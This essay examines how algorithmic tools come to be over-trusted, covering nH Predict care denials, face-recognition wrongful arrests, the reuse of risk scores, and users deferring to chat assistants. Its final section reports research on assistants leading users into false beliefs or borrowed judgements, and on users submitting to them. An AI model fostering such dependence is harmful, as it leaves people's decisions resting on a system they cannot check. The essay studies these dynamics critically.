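Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the plaintiffs the program's source code, the underlying data, the medical guidelines behind it and the company's general financial figures. The court chose well, because the dispute is about how the program was used rather than how it arrives at 17 days, which the source code would show. The appraisal forms should show what happened to people who allowed 25 days.

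In the order, the judge did not find that nH Predict decided anything. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions, and she left that question for later. She noted a 2024 Senate report which, according to the order, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer acquired a new contractor, new reviewers and new software together, so the rise in denials doesn't show which of them caused it.

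The case is still in its evidence-gathering stage. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed the defendants to amend their answer, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

### The inspector general's figures

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. Many readers connected its figures with the lawsuit.

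| | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests denied, all 19 insurers | 12% |
| Range between insurers | 0.4% to 23% |
| Denied when naviHealth handled the request | 14% |
| Denied when the insurer handled it | 11% |
| Denied when another contractor handled it | 9% |
| Denials that patients or providers appealed | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% |
| Appealed naviHealth denials overturned | 97% |

These figures concern approval for admission to a nursing facility, whereas the 1% target and the Lokken case mainly concern when a stay should end. The inspector general's summary does not mention an algorithm, and UnitedHealth Group says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's data. The plaintiffs allege that the program drove refusals of admission. If the company is right, the 97% figure is not evidence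 about the algorithm. Even if the company is wrong, the figure can't separate the algorithm's influence from that of training, incentives or hurried doctors.

The figures do support a narrower conclusion, that at least 17% of all denials were wrong if each reversal corrected a mistake. For every 1,000 denials, patients or their providers appealed about 180, and insurers reversed about 171 of those. The true share could be as high as 99%, depending on how many of the 820 unchallenged denials were also wrong. HHS OIG is similarly cautious, concluding that some patients initially went without necessary care and that the unchallenged denials are a cause for concern.

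Insurers that handled their own requests also refused 11% of them, and nearly all appealed denials across the whole group were overturned. An insurer can evidently issue denials that are overturned on appeal without giving its staff any particular program to follow. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare that documents from its inquiry indicated that insurers had sought ways to deny growing shares of this expensive care. In such a business, there would be pressure to deny care before any tool was introduced.

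The appeal rate also matters for the staff who make these decisions. If only 18% of wrong denials led to an appeal, a reviewer would learn of fewer than one in five. In the model above, learning of one in five was enough to raise the bar for disagreement to about 92%.

### Caseloads and seconds per case

A heavy caseload raises *e*, the effort of disagreeing, even if the paperwork stays the same. The case manager with 27 patients told STAT that her list had grown to 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, she has about 89 minutes per patient with 27 patients and 60 minutes with 40. She has to gather records, attend meetings and telephone families in that time, and she said it was impossible to process everything correctly. If the case for a longer stay takes an extra 45 minutes to assemble, it uses about half of the time for that patient in a week with 27 patients and three-quarters in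 a week with 40.

It is harder to tell whether the doctors above her have time to read the files. UnitedHealth Group reports about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors, who also review admissions. If every coordinator had 27 patients and a stay lasted 17 days, about 27 stays per doctor would end each working day. Doctors who had to review all of them would have about 18 minutes for each. If coordinators referred only one in four, each doctor would have more than an hour per case. This estimate is rough because it combines staffing from 2026 with a caseload from 2023. Whether the doctors have enough time depends on how many cases coordinators refer, which the company's records should show.

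At the extreme, decisions can go through too fast for anyone to have considered the case. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit that alleges a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the suit.

A doctor who signed one refusal a second could not have read the medical files. That pace would show that the doctor did not judge each claim, but not that the refusals were wrong. If 500 claims all lacked the same required document, a doctor who had checked the rule and looked at a sample could reasonably refuse them together. Whoever wrote the rule would then have made the real decision, and the doctor's signatures would add little beyond a name to hold accountable.

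Batches also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. A reviewer can approve a whole batch with one action, but to exclude a single claim she has to find it, open it, remove it and probably explain why. She will rarely do this if she has no reason to single out a particular claim. The benefits office could produce the same effect with a button that suspends every payment scoring above 80.

### Lowering the price of disagreement

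An office can require the same explanation for agreeing with the score as for disagreeing with it. If a caseworker has to write a page whether or not she suspends the payment, following the score no longer saves her work. Judging by the model, this alone would help only a little, because she would still be blamed more for a mistake if she had departed from the score. It would also help if the supervisor reviewed a random fifth of all decisions instead of every departure, so that mistakes made by following the score came to light as often as those made by departing from it.

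| Arrangement | b_f | b_d | Extra effort of departing | Bar for departing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and review only for departures | 2 | 10 | 1 | 92% |
| Reasons for every decision, review only for departures | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| Reasons only for departures, random review of all decisions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Reasons for every decision, random review of all decisions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

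The two changes work much better together than apart. Random review reduces the blame a caseworker has to fear for a wrong departure, so having to write a page of reasons becomes the main obstacle. Removing that requirement as well brings the bar for departing back to 50%.

Caseworkers who have to give written reasons soon start to paste in a standard paragraph. It may work better to have them name one document in the file that supports the decision. A supervisor can check that in a minute, and a caseworker who hasn't opened the file can't supply it.

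Equal duties make every case slower, so an office that wants real disagreement has to provide enough staff time for it. If a caseworker handles 40 flagged claims a week and needs an extra half hour for each one she contests, contesting ten takes five extra hours. Managers who leave those hours out of her schedule limit how often she can disagree, regardless of the guidance.

Workers also need a way to challenge patterns across decisions, as Lee and colleagues argue. One crew member wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining a single shift could not have answered that question. NaviHealth's staff recognised the problem with intravenous antibiotics by comparing cases. Each refusal on its own might have looked like a doctor's honest judgement. A regular meeting where staff can bring such patterns to someone with the power to change the rule would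 give them more influence than another button for overriding one result.

For systems that make decisions themselves, Lee and her colleagues recommend letting workers add circumstances that the software did not consider, and giving them explanations they can pass on to customers. Both measures would also help in an office where staff have come to treat a score as the decision. If a caseworker can record "employer filed the wrong tax form" beside a score of 85, her supervisor and the claimant can both examine her reason.

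Finally, employers should not set targets for agreement with the tool. They can still measure agreement and discuss a sudden change with the team concerned. But once the figure affects someone's appraisal, she has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case in front of her. A target for few appeals would not be much safer, since staff could meet it by discouraging people from appealing. Measures of patient outcomes, such as how many patients return to hospital within a month, are harder to satisfy just by following the tool.

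A target for agreement also makes it harder to tell whether the tool is accurate. If nH Predict estimates 17 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17, many patients will leave on day 17, and the estimate will look accurate. If those stays then enter the database, they will influence the estimates for later patients. To learn how long people with broken shoulders need to stay, an insurer would have to let some of them stay until their own doctors and therapists thought they were ready to leave.

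## How results are treated as proof, or reused, by people the tool was not written for

NaviHealth's case managers worked with the program whose estimates they had to meet, but other tools' results are passed on to people who have never seen the tool. A detective reads an analyst's email about a face search, a judge reads the detective's summary, and a deputy hundreds of miles away acts on the judge's warrant. If the warnings are lost along the way, the last reader sees a hint presented as fact. A result can also gain authority when someone uses it to settle a question it wasn't meant to answer.

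### From a similarity score to a warrant

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, they can search for the face in a database of booking photos or driving licences. Face recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers called a template, scores how similar the suspect's template is to each stored one, and lists the photos with the highest scores. An analyst looks through these candidates and may send one to the detective.

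Some systems print a similarity score as a percentage, but it is not the probability that two photos show the same person. The best candidate might score 93% even if the offender's photo isn't in the database, because somebody in any large collection will look most like him.

In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), Robert Dillon describes how a face search score of 93% led to his arrest. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a face search and reported Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a match. The investigator recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features." The restaurant's manager picked Dillon out of six photos, and a judge signed the warrant. Prosecutors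 later dropped the charges.

| Reader | What reached them | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant who ran the search | Photos of a screen | The sharper original video |
| Investigator | A "93% match" to one man | The other candidates, their scores, and any warning that the result was only a lead |
| Restaurant manager | Six photos | The fact that one man was there because software had found him similar to the suspect |
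| Judge | The 93% match and the manager's choice | The poor image, Dillon's denial, and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer |

This is one side's account. Some of it, including the missing warning in the sergeant's email, is what Dillon's lawyers believe but have not yet proved. They quote the 93% figure from the investigator's notes and the warrant papers.

If Dillon is right, the investigator also didn't tell the judge two things he knew. Dillon had told him by phone about a scar that runs from Dillon's hairline to his nose. A search of licence-plate cameras, which the investigator had requested, had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The department's written order calls face search results "strictly investigative leads", but it doesn't list any steps for checking a lead before asking for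 a warrant.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the person identified committed the crime. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes the case of Jason Vernau, whom the software correctly identified as the man in a video from a Miami bank. He had cashed a legitimate cheque there on the day of a fraud, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau spent three days in jail because detectives treated the identification as proof that he had committed the fraud.

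### Twenty false matches from one search

The chance of a false match depends heavily on how many photos the software searches. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons. One search of 200 million images, about as many as US immigration officers can search by phone, then produces on average

200,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 20

false matches. If the right person is in the database and the software finds him too, he is one of about 21 matches. Somebody who picked one at random would be wrong 95% of the time. If he isn't in the database, every match is false.

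The same error rate produces very few false matches when the software searches a small set of photos. Suppose an airport gate compares each passenger's face with photos of the 300 people booked on the flight. On average, there would be about one false match for every 33,000 passengers. An officer who hears that the software is wrong "once in ten million" therefore knows little about how far to trust a match unless she also knows how many photos it searched. For searches of the large database to produce only one false match per 100, the software could make only one error in 20 billion comparisons.

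The error rate here is invented. A real one depends on the quality of the picture and the score required for a match. A stricter cut-off removes false matches but also misses more people who are in the database. Several of the 200 million images may show the same person, so 20 false matches could mean fewer than 20 people. Ranking the matches helps when the picture is clear, because the right person usually comes near the top, but he may be far down the list if his face is shadowed and turned away from the camera.

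James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, estimated that software used by itself "would misidentify" people 96% of the time. *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Robert Williams's suit over his wrongful arrest in that city, quotes the remark. His figure was a guess, so its closeness to the 95% above is a coincidence. But the remark shows that a police chief who used the technology thought of it as a source of names to check.

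### Why a lineup adds less than it seems to

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, takes the same view. After Dillon's case, he said he would probably kick any detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest (Reason, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, 2026).

Jacksonville police had Jalil Richardson arrested for selling a stolen car after AI software rated him an 85% match to the seller. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, and he lost his job and his home. His wife told Action News Jax, in *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, that an officer had cited the 85% match as the reason for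 the charge.

The sheriff's office disputes this. In a statement quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), it said the software had only produced a possible suspect, and that the man who bought the car and his brother had then separately picked Richardson from a photo lineup. By this account, the detectives followed the sheriff's rule, since they had a match and two witnesses.

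The reply is unconvincing because the lineup depends on the search. A face search finds people who look like the offender. Officers then build a lineup by placing the candidate among "fillers", innocent people who resemble the candidate. Even if the candidate is innocent, he will usually look more like the offender than any filler does, because the software chose him for that resemblance. A witness with a good memory therefore has good reason to pick him.

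An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance before the lineup that the candidate is the offender. Witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. They pick an ordinary innocent suspect 7% of the time, but an innocent suspect who closely resembles the offender 40% of the time.

| Chance that the candidate is the offender | If an innocent candidate would look ordinary | If an innocent candidate would be a lookalike |
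|---|---|---|
| Before the lineup | 20% | 20% |
| After one witness picks him | 68% | 27% |
| After a second witness picks him | 95% | 36% |

A detective who treats the lineup as an ordinary one will be nearly certain after two witnesses, when he should still think he probably has the wrong man. The witnesses have done nothing wrong, but their evidence mostly shows that the candidate looks like the offender, which the software had already established.

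In St. Louis, a security guard suffered a brain injury in an assault and could barely remember anything. Police searched with a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, then put one of the candidates, Christopher Gatlin, into a lineup. The guard first leaned towards another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to think about a stocking cap. Gatlin spent well over a year in jail on that evidence. The Post reports that when Gatlin's lawyer asked the lead detective in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not."

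Gatlin has since added Amazon, whose software he says the police used, to his suit. Amazon told Biometric Update (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*) that its terms prohibit police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it doesn't know how the St. Louis police used it. The city's policy allowed police to use the results as long as they were not the sole basis for a decision. If the tool was Amazon's, the city permitted a use that Amazon prohibited, and the detectives went beyond what the city permitted.

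### What happens in other departments

The Post tried to find out how often police skip the checking. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of these shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 of the 40 had too little detail to judge. Among the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

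That is 65% of the departments with usable records. Among all 40, the share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, depending on what the 17 without usable records did. Both figures count departments rather than arrests, and one such case was enough to put a department among the 15. The people arrested without other evidence were not necessarily innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people on uncorroborated matches in four cases, and one of those people pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying suspects.

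Alain Vizcay Osorio later sued a detective in the same department. In August 2024 a man had tried to cash a bad cheque in Florence, and a face search returned an old booking photo of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name, which the detective took to be Osorio's. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective said in his sworn complaint only that he had found the photo with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. At this stage the judge had to take Osorio's account as true, so the ruling doesn't settle what the detective did.

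Phrases such as "investigative tools" leave out both the warnings and any mention of the face recognition software, so the next reader cannot ask how good the picture was. The Post found similar wording elsewhere, and Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* adds that some departments encourage officers to play down the use of face searches. Other officers claimed more than the software could support, including one whose report called an unchecked result a "100% match".

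The Daily Record's *'That wasn't me'* (2026) describes how a suggestion made using face recognition software came to be reported as a recognition in the case of Kimberlee Williams. A bank investigator in Maryland had circulated pictures of a woman who withdrew money with forged cheques. He told police in one county that someone had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that she was Williams. About a week later he wrote to two neighbouring counties that the woman "was recognized" as Williams. None of the charging papers mentioned face recognition. Scientists also drop qualifiers as a claim gains acceptance, but here nobody had tested the claim in between. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

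Officers in all three counties compared photos of the two women and thought they looked alike. A psychologist who studied the same photos for the newspaper saw different noses, eyes and moles. People may overlook such differences more easily when told that software has found a match. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler list among those wrongly arrested a man eight inches taller than the suspect and a woman who was eight months pregnant.

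*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, published by the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that the fault lies with police practice. The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, supports that. A face search linked her to bank thefts in North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, as summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant, and she spent more than five months in jail. If the lawsuit is accurate, Fargo police treated the match as an identification, while West Fargo police treated it as a weak lead. Fargo police first said that they had taken further steps independent of AI, and later acknowledged errors in the investigation.

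Better practice would not remove every cause, though. The software is built to pick lookalikes, and people can easily read a percentage beside a face as a probability. The people who see the software's mistakes are also often not the ones who act on its results. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director put the share of false alerts at about 10%. A former guard put it nearer 50% and said that staff joked about it. A police officer called to a single alert has no such experience. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, and the officer who arrested him suggested that somebody at the licensing agency might have conspired with him.

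By September 2026, researchers and civil liberties groups knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported on another man arrested by the Jacksonville sheriff's office. Sixteen is few for a technology that thousands of departments may use, but the count includes only people who learned how police had found them, and Williams did not find out for years. Police also credit face searches with solving many difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, federal investigators backed up their matches with phone locations and social media posts.

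### The app that outranks a birth certificate

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that gives officers a name on the spot, with no analyst or detective involved. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks travellers at the border, built the app, but officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use it to identify people they stop inside the country. An officer points the phone at somebody's face and the app searches a bank of 200 million images. According to the manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the officer can then see a name, a nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered that person's deportation.

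The name the tool gives is an estimate, while the deportation order shown with it on the screen is a legal record about whoever really has that name. An officer could easily treat both as equally certain.

CBP and ICE reportedly treat a match differently. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks other sources such as federal identity documents, according to a letter to the government from the privacy group EPIC and 24 other organisations (EPIC, 2025). For ICE, the main evidence is an account by Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees both agencies. He said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which an officer could follow even if a birth certificate contradicted it. This is an opposition politician's report of a conversation, and officers may not all act that way. The homeland security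 department, to which both agencies belong, told reporters it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

If Thompson's account is right, ICE has reversed the usual order of evidence by ranking a face match above a birth certificate. A birth certificate can be forged or borrowed, but an officer who doubts one can call the office that issued it. On the street, she can check a face match only against other documents, which the match supposedly overrides.

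404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, citing a CBP official's testimony, that the app gave two different wrong names for a woman detained during a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. An officer could tell that something was wrong without knowing who she was, because one person can't have two definitive identities. With only one scan, the officer would have had no such sign of the error.

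One woman's case doesn't show how often the app is wrong. ICE had used it about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Is Using New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* (2025). If only one use in 200 gave a wrong name, about 500 people would have been misidentified. Some would have had papers that could correct the mistake, if the officer accepted them.

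In November 2025 CBP also released a related app for local police who help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, it shows the officer an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. It doesn't show a score, or a name that the officer could compare with a driving licence.

### A score moves to a new decision

Mobile Fortify also uses face matching for a new purpose. CBP had used it mainly at airports and border crossings, where travellers expect to show a passport. On the street, many people carry no proof of citizenship, so a match that once confirmed a document may be the only evidence available.

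Scores that predict people's behaviour have also reached people they were not written for. The best-known example in American courts is COMPAS, a program that uses a questionnaire to rate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, named it for its purpose. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Prison and probation services use such tools to decide how closely to supervise someone and which programmes to offer, such as drug treatment.

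Wisconsin's corrections department began including COMPAS results in the reports it prepares on defendants before sentencing, so judges had a risk rating in front of them when choosing between probation and prison. The state's supreme court allowed this within limits in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. The tool's full name, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, partly fits this use, since alternative sanctions are punishments other than prison, which courts often choose.

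COMPAS may predict new crimes equally well for probation officers and judges, because it rates the same people for the same behaviour, but they use the score to make different decisions. Suppose a man scores high partly because he is unemployed and addicted to drugs. A probation officer can respond with treatment and help in finding work. A judge who responds with a longer sentence is assuming that prison will lower his risk, but the score doesn't measure whether it will. She also has to consider how serious the crime was and how much punishment he deserves, which the score doesn't measure either.

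Consumer credit records are used well beyond lending. A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on a debt. American employers may look at an applicant's credit report if the applicant agrees, and many insurers use credit records to price car and home insurance. Employers usually see the report itself and draw their own conclusions about honesty or reliability. Insurers use a separate score that analysts calculate from the same records to predict claims. An insurer can therefore check its score against past claims, while an employer who takes late payments as a sign of dishonesty is relying on a hunch.

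### Why scores travel so easily

In the example of the imaginary benefits office, the housing department had begun to rank applicants by their fraud scores. Interviewing 500 applicants for an hour each would take 500 hours, whereas adding the scores to a spreadsheet takes a few minutes and costs nothing, because the benefits office has already paid for them. The scores can also be sorted. The caseworker's notes on the same people would be more informative, but somebody would have to read them.

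The fraud score is also hard to contest. An applicant would know about a bad interview that lost her a place on the housing list, but she probably doesn't know that she has a fraud score. The housing officer who used the score can't explain how the vendor calculated it. If she complains, he will refer her to the benefits office, which will correctly answer that it never made a decision about her housing.

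The score also looks more reliable to people who don't work with the tool. The caseworkers have seen honest claimants with scores of 85, just as the casino's guards had seen false alerts. The housing officer sees only the column of numbers and knows that another department relies on them.

### When reuse is worth it

Suppose the housing department tests the score on 1,000 past tenants. Of the 100 who scored above 80, 12 fell behind with the rent, compared with 72 of the other 900. That is 12% against 8%, so the score predicts arrears a little. But a rule that rejected everyone above 80 would have turned away 88 tenants who paid and accepted 72 of the 84 who fell behind. A score can therefore predict something in its new use and still be a poor basis for decisions.

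The test also covers only people who have a score. Applicants who never claimed benefits have none, and a housing officer who sorts applicants by score may treat an empty cell as a clean record. The ranking would then favour people because they had not been poor enough to need help, whatever their history with landlords.

If 40 of the 100 high scorers had fallen into arrears and only 44 of the other 900, the score would contain useful information. Without it, housing officers would rely on their impressions, which nobody tests, so the decisions would still not be neutral. A new tool would need years of data on tenants and might do no better. In that situation, there is a reasonable case for reusing the old score, provided that the department tells applicants and lets them respond.

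The case is stronger still if the department uses the score to help people, for example by offering every high scorer a payment plan before the first rent is due. Of 100 high scorers, the 60 who would have paid anyway lose very little, and some of the other 40 may keep their homes. Rejecting all 100 on the basis of the same score would deny those 60 people a flat.

Even if a score predicts well everywhere, reusing it can concentrate its mistakes on the same people. Suppose the benefits office, the housing department and an employer each use a separate test that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the errors are unrelated. Only one good applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all three. If all three used the same score with the same cut-off, one in ten would be. Each organisation could show that its error rate had not changed, but the same people would be left without an income, a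 flat and a job. An applicant who got the mistake corrected at the benefits office would also have to find out where else her old score had been sent.

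## How general-purpose chat assistants come to be treated as authorities

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that let a person converse with a computer by typing. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned them into a question or a prompt to go on. If someone mentioned their mother, for example, it could respond by asking to hear more about their family. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can reply like this without knowing anything about the world.

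In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, yet soon after she began talking to it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists believed that ELIZA could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum had built it as a demonstration, and these reactions alarmed him. ELIZA couldn't tell anyone what to do, which limited the authority it could gain. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants don't have that limit, because they will usually answer "should I leave him?" as well as "is this comma right?".

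### A role that the user supplies

In the imaginary benefits office, somebody had to copy the fraud scores into a spreadsheet before the housing department could rank applicants with them. A caseworker can start using a chat assistant for decisions without any such step. She might ask it to shorten a letter, then ten minutes later paste in a claimant's explanation and ask whether to stop the payment. Both replies appear in the same window and in the same fluent prose. If the office bought the assistant for general office work, the contract doesn't distinguish between the two tasks. An auditor couldn't ask for the vendor's tests on benefit claims either, since the vendor never sold the product for that use.

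It is therefore harder to tell when an assistant's role has changed. The fraud score's contract used the word "assist", so an investigator could compare the contract with practice. The makers of chat assistants describe their products broadly and include advice among the uses. In a summary of its 2025 research on usage, OpenAI wrote that people value ChatGPT most as "an advisor". Somebody who asks it for advice is using it much as OpenAI presents it. Its role departs from that description only if the person stops weighing the advice and lets the reply settle the matter.

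People also find more uses for an assistant the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The task count includes every kind of task, out of 53, that a user has ever tried, so it can't fall even if she tries some of them only once. The increase in messages is better evidence that people come to use the assistant more, but it doesn't show whether they trust its advice on a new subject because it did well on an old one.

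### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined what people want from the assistant. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They selected one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, and used a language model to sort the messages so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025 some 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT every week.

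The researchers sorted messages by what the user wanted. In an *asking* message, the user seeks information or advice to be better informed or make a better decision. In a *doing* message, the user wants the assistant to produce something, such as an email or code. In an *expressing* message, the user does neither, for example when telling the assistant how the day went.

| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
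|---|---|---|---|
| All messages, July 2024 | about 46% | about 46% | just under 8% |
| All messages, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| All messages, whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work-related messages, whole period | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Requests to produce something ("doing") fell as a share of ChatGPT messages, but their number grew roughly fourfold between June 2024 and June 2025, while the number of questions grew more than sixfold. Total messages rose from 451 million to 2,627 million a day over that year.

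Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT probably improves people's work by providing decision support, but their "asking" category is too broad to show how often it does so. Their examples include "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about what to look for in a health plan. Only the second question involves a decision, and even there the user is asking what to consider rather than which plan to buy.

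The topics of the messages give some indication of how often people bring the assistant a decision. The study separates *seeking information*, where the answer should be the same for everybody, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, from *practical guidance*, which the assistant fits to the user, such as a training plan for a runner with a bad knee. Practical guidance was the most common topic, but about two-thirds of it was tutoring or how-to advice. Using a standard American list of work activities, the researchers classed 8.5% of all messages, and 10.6% of those about work, as making decisions and solving problems. This is probably closer to the share of messages that involve a decision, though it still includes requests for help with a broken formula.

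Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, but that was about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume. The share is a poor measure of how much the advice matters, because a person might ask about recipes 50 times and about a divorce once.

In August 2026, OpenAI published newer figures in *From asking to doing*, which presents ChatGPT as moving from answers to action. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished product at work as outside it. This compares two settings rather than two dates, so it can't show a change over time. Requests for images and other media have grown quickly, which gives the claim some support. But outside work, which now accounts for most messages, asking was still the largest category.

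Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages over the same period, and practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Rijo also reports that making decisions had become the most common use of ChatGPT at work in the United States, at about one request in five. The 10.6% from 2025 covers the whole world, and the newer analysis divides work into different activities, so comparing the two figures does not show that this use doubled.

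Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* points out that the 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of messages by the middle of that year, whereas OpenAI's newer series gives 18.3% for June 2025. Both used the same classifier instructions, but the researchers used different samples and averaged them differently. A difference of five or six percentage points between two editions may therefore reflect the method rather than a change in how people use ChatGPT.

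These numbers cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) states that the series leaves out the versions sold to large organisations and so probably understates business use. If the benefits office had bought such a version for its caseworkers, their questions about claimants would not appear in the series.

### From "you're the expert" to "I submit"

Message counts show what people ask, but not how they treat the answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

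They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about a situation are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a development project would clear a forest and the public can comment on it. Someone might believe an assistant's false claim that the land is scrub. She might accept its judgement that jobs matter more than wildlife, although that doesn't reflect her own values. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, short of time, send a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her position.

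A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each of these three outcomes, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it in daily life, and *authority projection*, which means treating the assistant as a source of superior or final guidance.

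A small language model first filtered out conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published the rates for authority projection at each level:

| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Typical words | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority in one field | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
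| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than herself | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

In a sample of 1.5 million, that makes about 8,600 mild cases, 180 moderate ones and 380 severe ones. The severe cases outnumber the moderate ones, although severe was the rarest level for nearly everything else the study measured. This may be because open submission is easy to recognise. A classifier can identify a user who addresses the assistant as "Master" from a single message, but a moderate rating requires evidence that the user regularly ranks the assistant's judgement above their own.

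The summaries of the severe conversations describe users who called themselves servants or possessions, asked permission for routine decisions, and deferred on relationships and money. Some of this was role play. In 15 to 20 cases, the sign of submission was a comment such as "Problem solved, my master" inside computer code. The classifier also flagged many conversations in which the user wanted the *assistant* to be the servant, the second most common arrangement among the 539 conversations the researchers grouped by role. In the most common, people treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser and asked it for direction on careers, relationships and other life decisions.

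The classifier's accuracy matters especially because what it looks for is so rare. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level. This is a generous test on a four-level scale, because a mild conversation rated as moderate passes. If the classifier rated 1 in 100 mild cases as moderate, it would produce about 86 false moderate cases, nearly half of the total. The filter erred in the other direction, throwing out roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second stage.

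### Handing over decisions without saying so

Few people say that they regard a chat assistant as an authority. Someone who asks whether to resign, reads the answer, types "thanks" and resigns the next morning would probably be rated "none" for authority projection. Similarly, no caseworker at the benefits office ever said that the fraud score was more reliable than her own judgment.

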